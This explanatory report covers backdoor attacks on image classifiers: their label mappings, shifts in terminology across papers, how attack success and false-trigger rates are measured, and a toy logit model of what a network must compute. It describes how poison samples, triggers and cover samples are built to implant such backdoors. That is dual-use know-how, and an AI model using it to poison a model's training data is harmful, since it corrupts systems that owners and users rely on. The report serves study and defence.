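# All-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific backdoors in classifiers

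## Classifier backdoors and the ways they relabel inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone implants in a machine-learning model before it goes into use. The model works as its owner expects until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. The standard example is a road-sign classifier that recognises stop signs well enough but labels a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a classifier in *BadNets* and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office.

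The example does not specify what the note does to other signs. An attacker may want the classifier to label every sign with a note on it as a speed limit, which researchers now call an all-to-one backdoor. The note could instead make the classifier label each kind of sign as a different wrong kind, which is an all-to-all backdoor. Or it could work on stop signs but not on warning signs, which makes the backdoor source-specific. Most attacks and defenses in the literature assume the all-to-one case, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. Whether the other kinds are harder to implant is a separate question from whether defenses built for all-to-one backdoors catch them, and both answers depend on definitions that sometimes differ between papers.

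### Triggers, poison samples and the attacker

A classifier with K classes takes an input, usually an image, and returns K numbers, one per class, that can be read as probabilities. It predicts the class with the largest number. For MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, K is ten. If the classifier is a neural network, training adjusts its many weights so that its predictions on a collection of labelled examples match the labels as closely as possible. The owner then measures accuracy on a validation set, which contains labelled examples not used in training.

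A trigger can be almost anything the network can detect. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel, and also a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of MNIST digit images, after checking that this corner is always dark in ordinary ones. Later attacks have used eyeglasses, faint noise over the whole picture and slight warping. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also describes triggers that the attacker does not have to add, such as the colour of a green car.

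Attackers usually implant a backdoor by putting poison samples into the training set. A poison sample is a training example that carries the trigger and the attacker's label, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set made up of these samples. Gu and colleagues picked a random fraction of the MNIST training images, added copies of them with the bright pixel, gave each copy the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. The network learns to read digits from the ordinary images and how to respond to the bright pixel from the poison samples. The owner's accuracy check does not expose the backdoor because the validation set contains no triggers.

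Gu and colleagues explained the idea with a larger system in which one network classifies the digit, a parallel network detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the normal answer whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who must deliver a network with the owner's chosen architecture cannot add these parts, but can use poisoned training to make the network imitate them through its weights alone.

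Papers differ on who the attacker is, which affects how to read their results. In *BadNets* the attacker is a hired trainer. The user sends a network design and a training set, the trainer sends back weights, and the user accepts them if accuracy on the validation set reaches an agreed figure. The trainer can poison the data, change the learning rate or write the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used some of this freedom, changing the learning rate and batch size in some of their digit attacks because the training error would not otherwise converge.

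A data supplier does not have this freedom. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who controls some of the sources of training data and knows the network's architecture and optimizer settings, but does not interfere with the training process. Wang, Tian and colleagues also assume that the attacker is a data provider, and test the attack with and without knowledge of the victim's training set-up. By contrast, *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) gives the attacker full access to the model.

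Li and colleagues order these situations by the attacker's power, from supplying a dataset, to running the training platform, to handing over a finished model. An attack that works for a data supplier also works for a hired trainer, who can do everything the supplier can, but an attack that works for a trainer may not work for a supplier. For example, if a trainer implants an all-to-all backdoor after tuning the optimizer, that is only weak evidence that someone could do the same by adding a few hundred images to a public dataset.

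### The label mapping

Number the classes 0 to K − 1 and let y be the true class of an input x. Write T(x) for the same input with the trigger added. A backdoored classifier f should then satisfy two conditions:

f(x) = y, and f(T(x)) = G(y).

The label mapping G takes the true class and returns the label the attacker wants for a triggered input of that class. The notation varies (Li and colleagues use S, Doan and colleagues use η). Each kind of backdoor corresponds to a kind of label mapping.

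- **All-to-one:** G(y) = t for every y, where t is one fixed target class.
- **All-to-all:** G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, so that each class moves to the next one and the last wraps round to class 0.
- **All-to-X:** the attacker divides the K classes into X groups C₁, …, C_X and gives each group its own target, so that G(y) = tᵢ whenever y belongs to Cᵢ.
- **Source-specific:** G(y) = t if y belongs to a chosen set S of source classes, and G(y) = y otherwise.

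The all-to-all formula works only if the class numbers start at 0. Li and colleagues number the classes from 1 to K in their survey, so the formula as they give it would send class K − 1 to a class 0 that does not exist.

All-to-one and all-to-all backdoors are the extreme cases of the all-to-X family. With X = 1, there is one group and one target, which is all-to-one. With X = K, every class forms its own group and has its own target, which is all-to-all. Wang, Tian and colleagues stress that the trigger is the same across groups, so only an input's true class determines its target. A source-specific backdoor becomes all-to-one when its set of source classes, S, includes every class.

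The table below shows an example with ten digits. The all-to-one target is 0. The all-to-X attack relabels digits 0–3 as 9, 4–6 as 0, and 7–9 as 4. The source-specific attack relabels a 7 with the trigger as 0 and should leave the labels of other digits unchanged. Each entry is the intended label for an image with the trigger, but a real network will not produce the intended label every time.

| True class | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-X (X = 3) | Source-specific |
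|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

One can also draw each column as a ten-by-ten grid, with true classes down the side and predicted classes along the top. A clean classifier ignores the trigger, so all its entries lie on the diagonal. An all-to-one backdoor moves every entry into the column for class 0, which changes the prediction for only nine classes because a triggered 0 is still classified as 0. An all-to-all backdoor shifts every entry one column over, wrapping around at the edge, so each predicted class still receives exactly one true class. A source-specific backdoor moves only one entry off the diagonal. A defender might overlook it partly because the other nine classes are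 classified correctly even when the trigger is on the image.

These four formulas are only a few of the possible mappings. With ten classes, there are ten billion functions from classes to classes. The cyclic shift is one of the 1,334,961 that move every class and never send two classes to the same place. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, earlier multi-target attacks used either the cyclic shift or a random assignment, and they argue that the choice considerably affects how well the attack works. Gu and colleagues briefly mention an attacker who wants to swap two labels, an attack that is source-specific and has two targets.

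Some attacks have no label mapping in this sense, because two triggered images of the same class may carry different labels, so the new label is not a function of y. Gu and colleagues also tried a random target attack on their traffic signs, giving each poison sample a random incorrect label to ruin accuracy whenever the trigger appeared. The All2Random rule in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of attacks with several triggers, similarly draws a fresh random label for each poison sample. In a random mapping, by contrast, the attacker draws the targets once, and every image of a class follows the same rule.

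### How the names arose

*BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, defined two attacks on MNIST, neither of them all-to-one. The all-to-all attack relabelled triggered images of digit i as digit i + 1, the same definition used today. The "single target attack" relabelled triggered images of one digit i as one other digit j, and Gu and colleagues ran it for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Their single target attack on traffic signs also had one source class and one target class, with triggered stop signs relabelled as speed limit signs. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) kept the definition of the single target attack and contrasted misclassifying a single digit with misclassifying all of them.

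The original single target attack in *BadNets* had one source class and one target class. It was not quite a source-specific backdoor in the modern sense, because its definition covers only triggered images of digit i and does not specify how the model should classify triggered images of other digits. The meaning of "single target" shifted over the next few years. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) still uses "single target attack" for one pair of source and target, and "universal attack" for a trigger that works on any class. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), "single-target" means one target for all classes, in contrast to a "multi-target scenario", which the paper equates with all-to-all. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the *BadNets* method as using a single target label for all poison samples, and *Adversarial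 Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) treats all-to-one and all-to-all as the standard pair.

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) later gave "single-target" yet another sense. It counts the cyclic all-to-all attack as single-target because an input from a given class can reach only one other class. Doan and colleagues make the same objection to the name "all-to-all", which wrongly suggests that an attacker can send any input to any class. Under the cyclic shift, a triggered 3 becomes a 4, and the attacker cannot make it a 9.

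Tang and colleagues distinguish source-agnostic backdoors, whose trigger works on images of every class, from source-specific ones, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction with the terms "class-agnostic" and "class-specific". Its first definition of class-specific is broader and requires only that the trigger's effect depend on the source class. Read literally, that definition includes all-to-all backdoors, although the attack the review goes on to describe sends inputs from certain classes to one target.

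The abbreviation SSBA is even more confusing. Wang, Gao and colleagues' *CASSOCK* (2022) and *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) use it for source-specific backdoor attack. Other papers use it for *sample-specific* backdoor attack, in which every poisoned image gets its own version of the trigger, regardless of which classes the backdoor affects. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) lists results for "SSBA" and "SSBA-A2A", where A2A evidently means all-to-all. SSBA can hardly mean source-specific there, since a source-specific backdoor leaves inputs from some classes unaffected and an all-to-all backdoor relabels inputs from every class. A reader who compares detection rates for "SSBA" across papers without checking which meaning each one uses may be comparing two unrelated attacks.

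### One-class poison, one-class effects and one trigger per target

The most common substantive confusion is between the class the poison samples come from and the classes the trigger affects. *BadPatches* (2025) defines a source-specific attack as one in which the attacker picks the poison samples from a single class, but this does not confine the trigger's effect to that class. Tang and colleagues showed this with GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. They put a box-shaped trigger on 200 images from one class, about 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them as class 0. The trained network then classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as class 0. It had apparently learned to associate the box with class 0 and made limited use of the sign underneath.

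To make a backdoor truly source-specific, the attacker has to train the network to ignore the trigger on inputs from non-source classes. This is usually done with cover samples, which are triggered images from those classes that keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when he shows the trigger, but still correctly identifies other people who show it. Whether a backdoor is source-specific depends on how the trained model classifies triggered inputs, so reporting only how the attacker chose the poisoned samples does not establish it.

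Backdoors in which each target class has its own trigger are often grouped with all-to-all attacks as "multi-target" backdoors. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives each target label its own set of positions in the image, so that a patch in the top left region produces label 1 and a patch elsewhere produces another label. Doan and colleagues train a generator that produces a trigger for any image x and target class c, aiming for f(T(c, x)) = c. With these backdoors, the attacker chooses the output at inference time by choosing the trigger, regardless of the image's true class. An all-to-all backdoor instead uses a fixed trigger, and the output depends on the image's true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues consider the One-to-N attack, a well-known design with several triggers, to be essentially a bundle of all-to-one backdoors, and report that some all-to-one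 defenses can mitigate it for that reason. Results on One-to-N are therefore poor evidence about single-trigger attacks with several targets.

When backdoors are said to "flip" or "relabel" inputs, the terms refer to the classifier's predictions at test time. The classifier may predict 0 for an image of a 7 that contains the trigger, but the image's true class is still 7, and the attacker may not have changed the label of any 7 in the training set. Corrupting training labels without a trigger is a different attack. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from classical data poisoning, which aims to make the model worse in general, and from a newer kind of poisoning that makes it fail on particular unmodified images. Some backdoor attacks change no training labels. In these clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and the network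 still learns to associate the trigger with that class.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by "labeling strategy". The term can be mistaken for the label mapping, but it refers to whether the poison samples carry false or correct labels. The survey's taxonomy has no category for the mapping, and it describes a classification backdoor as one that typically sends any input with the trigger to one target label.

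## How attack success and false triggering are measured

Papers on backdoors usually report the percentage of ordinary inputs the model labels correctly and the percentage of triggered inputs it gives the label the attacker wants. These percentages describe an all-to-one backdoor fairly well, but they can hide a failure in a source-specific backdoor and make a successful all-to-all attack look weak.

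To get the second percentage, the researcher adds the trigger to every test image, runs the images through the model, and counts how many images of each true class receive each label. These counts fill the grid of true classes against predicted classes described above. *UMD* (2023), which presents a method for detecting backdoored models, uses single cells of this grid. Its "pair-based" success rate is the share of triggered images from one class that the model assigns to one particular other class. Most papers add cells together instead, but they differ in which cells they add.

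### Three rates and their denominators

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly:

clean accuracy = (test inputs with f(x) = y) ÷ (all test inputs)

Clean accuracy is calculated the same way for every mapping because it involves no trigger. Researchers compare it with that of a similar network trained on unpoisoned data, since a large drop might alert the owner. Average accuracy can hide a drop in a single class. With ten classes of equal size, one class can lose ten points while the average loses one. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) therefore also measures accuracy on the target class alone, and finds that the poison had a negligible effect on either figure. Gu and colleagues reported the error for each digit separately for their all-to-all attack.

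The attack success rate covers only the classes whose label the mapping changes. Call this set A, so that G(y) ≠ y for every class in it:

attack success rate = (test inputs with y in A and f(T(x)) = G(y)) ÷ (test inputs with y in A)

For an all-to-one backdoor, A contains every class except the target. For an all-to-all backdoor, A contains every class. For an all-to-X backdoor, A contains every class except a target that belongs to its own group. For a source-specific backdoor, A is the set S of source classes.

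An all-to-one score has to leave out the target class. If the target is 0, a triggered 0 that the model labels 0 is no evidence of a backdoor. With 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, a clean model that ignores the trigger and recognises 94% of zeros would put 940 triggered zeros in class 0, and so score at least 9.4% if the target class were included. Including it matters less when there are many classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face-recognition system with 1,283 people and ten test images of each, so the target person accounts for less than 0.1% of the images.

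The false-trigger rate applies to source-specific backdoors and covers the classes that the trigger should not affect:

false-trigger rate = (test inputs with y not in S, y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (test inputs with y not in S and y ≠ t)

It leaves out the target class for the same reason. The other three mappings have no unaffected classes to test, apart from any class that the mapping sends to itself.

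The next table applies these rules to the four example mappings of the previous section, with 1,000 test images per class.

| Mapping | Images counted for attack success | Images counted for false triggering |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, target 0 | 9,000 (classes 1–9) | none |
| All-to-all | 10,000 | none |
| All-to-X, with three groups | 10,000 | none |
| Source-specific, 7 to 0 | 1,000 (class 7) | 8,000 (classes 1–6, 8 and 9) |

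CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs whose test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) measures attack success over 1,000 triggered images for its attacks with one source class and over 9,000 for its all-to-one attack.

Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Gu and colleagues report the error on backdoored images, so their error of 0.09% corresponds to a success rate of 99.91%. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise record the answer as "not sure". Their success rates are therefore stricter than those of papers that take the most probable class. There is also no agreed threshold for calling an attack successful. Chen and colleagues aim for more than 90%, while *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers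 Without Access to the Training Set* suggests 80% as a possible minimum.

### A worked count

Suppose an attacker wants triggered 7s to become 0s and wants the trigger to do nothing to other digits. The tester has 1,000 images of each digit, adds the trigger to all of them, and gets these counts:

| True class | Images | Labelled 0 | Labelled correctly | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (source) | 1,000 | 970 | 20 | 10 |
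| 1–6, 8 and 9 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5,500 | 500 |
| 0 (target) | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. The false-trigger rate is 2,000 out of 8,000, or 25%. If the tester included the target class among the non-source classes, the same model's false-trigger rate would be 2,990 out of 9,000, or 33.2%. If the tester pooled all the images, including the source class, it would be 3,960 out of 10,000, or 39.6%.

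The false-trigger rate also excludes the 500 images in the last column of the second row, because the model did not assign them to class 0. The trigger may still have caused their misclassification. Under the mapping, the model should label all 8,000 images correctly, but it did so for only 5,500, or 68.75%. Reporting the model's accuracy on non-source images with and without the trigger would show how much the trigger reduces it.

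Suppose a different model labels every triggered image 0. Its attack success rate is 100% under the all-to-one mapping but 10% under the all-to-all mapping, because only the triggered 9s should become 0s in the all-to-all case.

A rate measured on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about half a point when the true value is 97%, and differences between training runs can be larger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* trained 25 networks with triggers that altered four randomly chosen pixels, and their success rate was 97.8% plus or minus 3.5 points. A one-point difference between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is more effective if each figure comes from a single trained network.

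### Why a source-specific backdoor needs two numbers

A model that labels every input 0 has a success rate of 100% on the 7s, compared with 97% in the worked count. Success rate alone can therefore rank a backdoor that ignores the source class above a source-specific one.

Tang and colleagues measured how far the two rates can diverge by running a larger version of the box-trigger experiment described above, with 2,000 poison samples instead of 200 and class 0 still the target. When all the poison samples came from one class, the trained network classified 99.6% of triggered images from that class as class 0, and 67.1% of triggered images from all classes. When the same number of poison samples came from ten classes, the success rate for the source classes hardly changed, at 99.4%, but the rate for all classes rose to 95.8%.

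*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* reports the same problem on CIFAR-10 and calls it collateral damage. Its networks were poisoned with triggered automobiles labelled as trucks. For each network, the paper adds the trigger to the test images of each of the eight remaining classes and records the share that the network labels as trucks. With 25 networks for each of two triggers, this gives 200 "class collateral damage rates" per trigger. Many of the networks labelled large shares of the triggered images from other classes as trucks. The paper attributes this to patterns in some of these classes that are similar to those of the source class. *L-RED* (2020) suggests another explanation, that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. In its experiments with class 1 as the source, classes 3 and 9 suffered more collateral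 damage than the other non-source classes.

An average false-trigger rate should be reported with the highest rate for any single class, because a trigger can affect some classes much more than others. If eight non-source classes have an average rate of 12.5%, the trigger may work occasionally on all of them, or every time on one and never on the other seven. *UMD* reports success rates for each pair of classes, and some pairs that the attacker never poisoned had rates above 80%.

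A low false-trigger rate also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a clean model makes mistakes too. A model with 94% clean accuracy mislabels 600 of 10,000 images. If it spreads those errors evenly over the ten labels, it assigns about 60 of the 9,000 images outside the target class to the target class (0.7%) with no trigger present. The formal definition in *L-RED* therefore counts collateral damage only when the trigger sends a class to the target significantly more often than the classifier already confuses the two on clean images.

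The same quantity, or something close to it, appears under several names:

| Name | Used by | Triggered inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wang, Gao and colleagues | Non-source classes |
| Misclassification rate (outside the source class) | Tang and colleagues | Classes other than the source |
| Global misclassification rate | Tang and colleagues | All classes, source included |
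| Class collateral damage rate | *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* | One class at a time, neither source nor target |

"False positive rate" is the most confusing of these names. In tests of defenses, such as Tang and colleagues' test of an input filter, a false positive is a harmless input or model that the defense flags as malicious. Wang, Gao and colleagues use the term mainly for false triggering, but they also apply it to a face-recognition user whose glasses merely resemble the attacker's. That user may belong to a class the attacker intended to affect, but the glasses are the wrong trigger.

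Wang, Gao and colleagues also report that earlier source-specific attacks have low success rates when the attacker suppresses false triggering. The two rates are therefore informative only when reported together for the same trained model, because the best success rate from one setting and the best false-trigger rate from another would not describe any single model.

### The ceiling on all-to-all success

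An all-to-all model has to recognise a triggered 3 as a 3 in order to classify it as a 4. If it recognises the true class of a triggered image with probability a and then always outputs the next class, its attack success rate is a. Since the trigger carries no information about the true class, a should be about the same as clean accuracy. An all-to-one model doesn't need to recognise the true class, because it only has to detect the trigger.

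*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* describes an attack in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, the all-to-one version had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and an attack success rate of 99.32%. The all-to-all version had a similar clean accuracy, 94.49%, but its success rate was about six points lower, at 93.16%. If the all-to-all model had shifted the label of every image it could classify correctly, and no others, its success rate would have been 94.49%, which is 1.33 points above its actual rate but still almost five points below the all-to-one rate.

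The effect is clearer where clean accuracy is low. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger. One of its tasks is to sort CelebA face photographs into eight classes, built from three attributes such as smiling, and even an unattacked network does poorly on it. The table shows the WaNet results alongside those of the input-aware attack. Its second row gives results for the same CIFAR-10 models when the researchers heavily blurred the test images.

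| Attack and dataset | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: attack success | All-to-one: clean accuracy | All-to-one: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 93.16% | 94.65% | 99.32% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10, heavy blur | 34.76% | 35.29% | 35.24% | 99.67% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 93.36% | 94.15% | 99.55% |
| WaNet, CelebA | 78.73% | 78.58% | 78.99% | 99.33% |
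| WaNet, MNIST | 99.44% | 95.90% | 99.52% | 99.86% |

Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all attack comes closest to its ceiling on CelebA, where its 78.58% success rate is only 0.15 points below clean accuracy. They describe this result as their lowest, though still harmful. The attack falls furthest short on MNIST, the easiest dataset, where its success rate is 3.5 points below clean accuracy. Both papers say that all-to-all success drops slightly because the target label varies from input to input. That may explain the MNIST result, but on CIFAR-10 and CelebA most of the drop comes from the model's ordinary recognition errors.

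The ceiling is only a rule of thumb. In the blurred row, attack success is half a point higher than clean accuracy. A model can also output the target class by accident, for instance by missing the trigger on a 3 and misreading the digit as a 4. Reporting all-to-all success as a fraction of clean accuracy is still sensible, and gives 98.6% for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 and 96.4% for WaNet on MNIST. The average also hides variation between classes. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, point out that an all-to-all attack on K classes amounts to K attacks that share a trigger, each with one source and one target. With ten classes, a 90% success rate could mean that nine of these attacks always succeed and the tenth always fails.

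Clean accuracy limits attack success less strictly for the other mappings. An all-to-X model only has to identify the right group of classes, so confusing two classes with the same target doesn't lower its success rate. A source-specific model can push its success rate above its clean accuracy on the source class by responding to anything that looks roughly like that class, but this raises its false-trigger rate.

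### Tests with the wrong trigger

The false-trigger rate measures how often the attacker's trigger activates the backdoor on inputs from non-source classes. Other tests use different triggers to check whether the model has learned the attacker's particular pattern or something broader.

Chen and colleagues measured an "attack success rate with a wrong key", where a key might be a particular pair of glasses. This is the share of inputs with a key other than the attacker's that the model assigns to the target, excluding inputs that really belong to the target. They hold that an effective attack should score 0%. For this test they dropped the 0.85 probability requirement, so a wrong assignment to the target counted against the attack even when its probability was lower.

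*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* uses a "cross-trigger" test, which puts the trigger generated for one image on another image. Cross accuracy is the share of these images that the model still labels correctly. On CIFAR-10 it was 88.16% for the all-to-one attack and 89.40% for the all-to-all attack. When the researchers trained an all-to-one model without cross-trigger examples, its clean accuracy and attack success were as good as before, but its cross accuracy was only around 10%. A model that sends every cross-triggered image to one target would score 10% on ten equal classes, because it would label only the target class's images correctly. An all-to-all model that changed the label of every cross-triggered image would score close to zero.

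Nguyen and Tran use a similar measure, noise accuracy, which is how often the model still returns the true class after they add random noise to the warping. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.55% in the all-to-one case and 91.47% in the all-to-all case. When they left images with noisy warping out of training, clean accuracy and attack success remained similar, but the model learned to detect pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warping itself.

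A backdoor can have high cross or noise accuracy without being source-specific. The all-to-one input-aware backdoor does fairly well on the cross-trigger test, yet its correct trigger works on images of every class. These accuracies also combine two kinds of error. If accuracy falls from 94.65% on clean images to 88.16% in the cross-trigger test, the wrong trigger may have activated the backdoor in some images and only obscured the object in others. The wrong-key rate separates these errors because it counts only images classified as the target class.

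In the opposite control, Tang and colleagues pasted the trigger box onto random images that belonged to none of the traffic-sign classes. Networks poisoned without cover samples assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, even when all the poison samples came from a single class. This fits the earlier evidence that the networks made little use of the sign, but the test cannot replace the false-trigger rate because it does not show how the box interacts with a real sign.

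### Scoring a defense

A defense that repairs a model or cleans its inputs should reduce the attack success rate without losing much clean accuracy. For an all-to-all backdoor, these two figures can still mislead. A defended model that no longer labels a triggered 3 as a 4 may label it as a 9, which lowers the success rate and leaves the answer wrong. The missing figure is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label back:

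recovery rate = (test inputs with y in A that the defended model labels y when triggered) ÷ (test inputs with y in A)

Every class in A has a target different from itself, so the success rate and the recovery rate add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the defended model assigns to neither their true class nor their target class. For example, if a defense leaves clean accuracy at 93%, cuts all-to-all success from 93% to 5%, and has a recovery rate of 90%, it has nearly removed the backdoor. With a recovery rate of only 40%, the model would still mislabel 60% of triggered inputs, so the attack would remain largely effective for an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail.

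A fall in attack success does not always mean that a defense works. Heavy blur cut the success rate of the all-to-all input-aware attack from 93.16% to 35.29%, but clean accuracy also fell to 34.76%. The model probably still shifted labels but could no longer recognise the objects. Blur did not reduce the success of the all-to-one version.

Some papers measure repair directly. Wang, Gao and colleagues report a "repair rate" for Februus, a defense that removes the part of an image that most influences the prediction and fills in the gap. The rate was 60.8% for a standard source-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10 and 5.7% for the strongest of their attacks.

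A low recovery rate does not prove that the backdoor survives, because the trigger may cover part of the object or distort it. The fair comparison is with a clean network's accuracy on the same triggered images.

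## Theory: what a network must compute to tie a trigger to a class

Gu and colleagues extended their thought experiment about parallel networks to the all-to-all attack on digits. Two of the networks are copies of an ordinary digit classifier, but one has its outputs renumbered so that it outputs 4 for a 3 and 0 for a 9. A third network detects only the trigger. If the trigger is present, the third network passes on the renumbered copy's output, and otherwise it passes on the unchanged copy's.

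Renumbering outputs takes no learning, but in an all-to-all backdoor the third network also has to choose between two complete sets of answers, so the trigger's effect depends on the digit. An all-to-one backdoor needs the detector but no second copy. Poisoned training has to reproduce this behaviour in the weights of a single network, and some label mappings require much less computation from those weights than others.

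### A trigger that shifts every score by a fixed amount

Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. Each logit is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and the vector of these activations is called the representation. So if a trigger adds the same vector to every image's representation, it changes each class's logit by the same amount for every image.

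The toy model below is original to this report. Suppose an input's own class has logit m > 0 and all other classes have logit 0. The trigger adds a fixed amount c(k) to the logit of each class k.

An all-to-one backdoor is easy to build this way. If the trigger raises the target class's logit by more than m and leaves the other logits unchanged, the network assigns every triggered input to the target class.

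A source-specific backdoor is also possible. Let m = 10, with 7 as the source class and 0 as the target. The trigger lowers the logit of 7 by 20 and raises the logit of 0 by 5:

| Triggered image | Logit of 7 | Logit of 0 | Highest other logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −20 | 5 | 10 (class 3) | 3 |
| 0 | −20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The trigger changes the logits of every image in the same way, but only the 7s change label, because only their label depended on the logit that the trigger lowered. The backdoor works for any rise between 0 and 10 in the target's logit, as long as the source's logit falls below the target's.

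A cyclic all-to-all backdoor is impossible in this model. For an input of class y, the next class must beat the true one:

c(y + 1) > m + c(y), for every y, with class numbers wrapping round at K.

When we add up the K inequalities, each c(k) appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves 0 > Km, which is false.

The model also rules out any other mapping that moves classes to two different targets. If the trigger moves some class to t, then c(t) must be larger than every other c(k), and only one class can have the largest value. A fixed shift can therefore move any choice of source classes, but only to a single target.

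Published analyses use similar reasoning. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of many backdoor attacks, describes an attack as a shift of the input in feature space and notes that the part of the model after the features is often a single layer and behaves almost linearly. Its argument covers two classes, with inputs shifted in only one direction. *IU* (2026) calculates the average shift a trigger causes in the features and the resulting difference in logits, but it uses a separate trigger for each target class, so each shift has only one target.

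### Where the equal-logit assumption breaks

The result for cyclic all-to-all backdoors still holds when the logits of the wrong classes differ, as they do in real classifiers, where a picture of a cat usually gets a higher score for "dog" than for "truck". Take one correctly classified image from each class. To move the image of class y to the next class, the trigger must make c(y + 1) − c(y) larger than y's lead over y + 1. Those leads are all positive because the images were correctly classified, so the differences would need a positive sum. They add up to zero round the cycle, so the trigger cannot move every image to its next class.

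If a trigger only adds a fixed shift to the logits, an all-to-all attack must fail on at least one image in any set of K correctly classified images, one from each class. With ten equally common classes, a fixed shift therefore cannot take the all-to-all success rate much above 90%. Gu and colleagues' all-to-all network on MNIST had an average error of 0.56% on triggered digits, so it must have learned something other than a fixed shift of the logits.

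The rule against several targets depends on the assumption. Suppose cat images score 10 for cat, 8 for dog and 0 for everything else, and car images score 10 for car, 8 for truck and 0 for everything else. A trigger that adds 5 to both dog and truck turns cats into dogs and cars into trucks, and leaves dogs and trucks as they are. This is an all-to-X backdoor with two targets, and it works because the intended target already had the second-highest score. It would fail if the mapping also sent dogs to cats, because that would create a loop. The all-to-X example in the earlier table of mappings contains such a loop, from 0 to 9 to 4 to 0, so no fixed shift can produce it.

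In this model, the easiest targets are the classes that the network already confuses with the source. For all-to-X attacks, Wang, Tian and colleagues instead recommend giving each group of classes a target far away in feature space, arguing that nearby targets cause overlap and interfere with learning. If their networks relied on fixed shifts, distant targets should have been the worse choice.

Unequal logits also degrade the source-specific backdoor, but only gradually. With the numbers used above, an untidy 8 that scores 10 for 8 and 6 for 0 gets 11 for 0 when the trigger is present, which is a false trigger. A 7 that scores 6 for 1 becomes a 1, because the target only reaches 5. Raising the target's logit by 8 would correct the 7 but would also push more of the other digits to 0. The attacker needs a rise large enough to lift the target above every class except the source on source images,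 but smaller than the true class's lead over the target on all other images. If no such rise exists, raising the success rate also raises the false-trigger rate.

### Making the trigger depend on the class

The parallel networks of the thought experiment fit into one formula. Let τ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, let z be the logits of the clean classifier, and let P be the operation that renumbers them. The combined system outputs

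z + τ(Pz − z),

whereas a fixed shift outputs z + τc. In the first formula the trigger multiplies a quantity that depends on the image. Renumbering is a linear operation, so it is not the obstacle. The network has to switch between two linear operations according to the trigger, and a linear last layer cannot do that by itself.

Earlier layers can detect a class and the trigger together. Most modern networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Let e(y) be 1 if an earlier layer has recognised class y and 0 if not, and let τ be 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if not. The unit max(0, e(y) + τ − 1) then outputs 1 only if the image belongs to class y and carries the trigger. Connecting this unit to the logit of class y + 1 with a weight of 2m, and doing the same for every class, produces the all-to-all backdoor with K such units. An all-to-X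 backdoor needs one unit per group. This matches Wang, Tian and colleagues' account of these attacks, in which the model recognises the group of classes and then predicts the target assigned to it.

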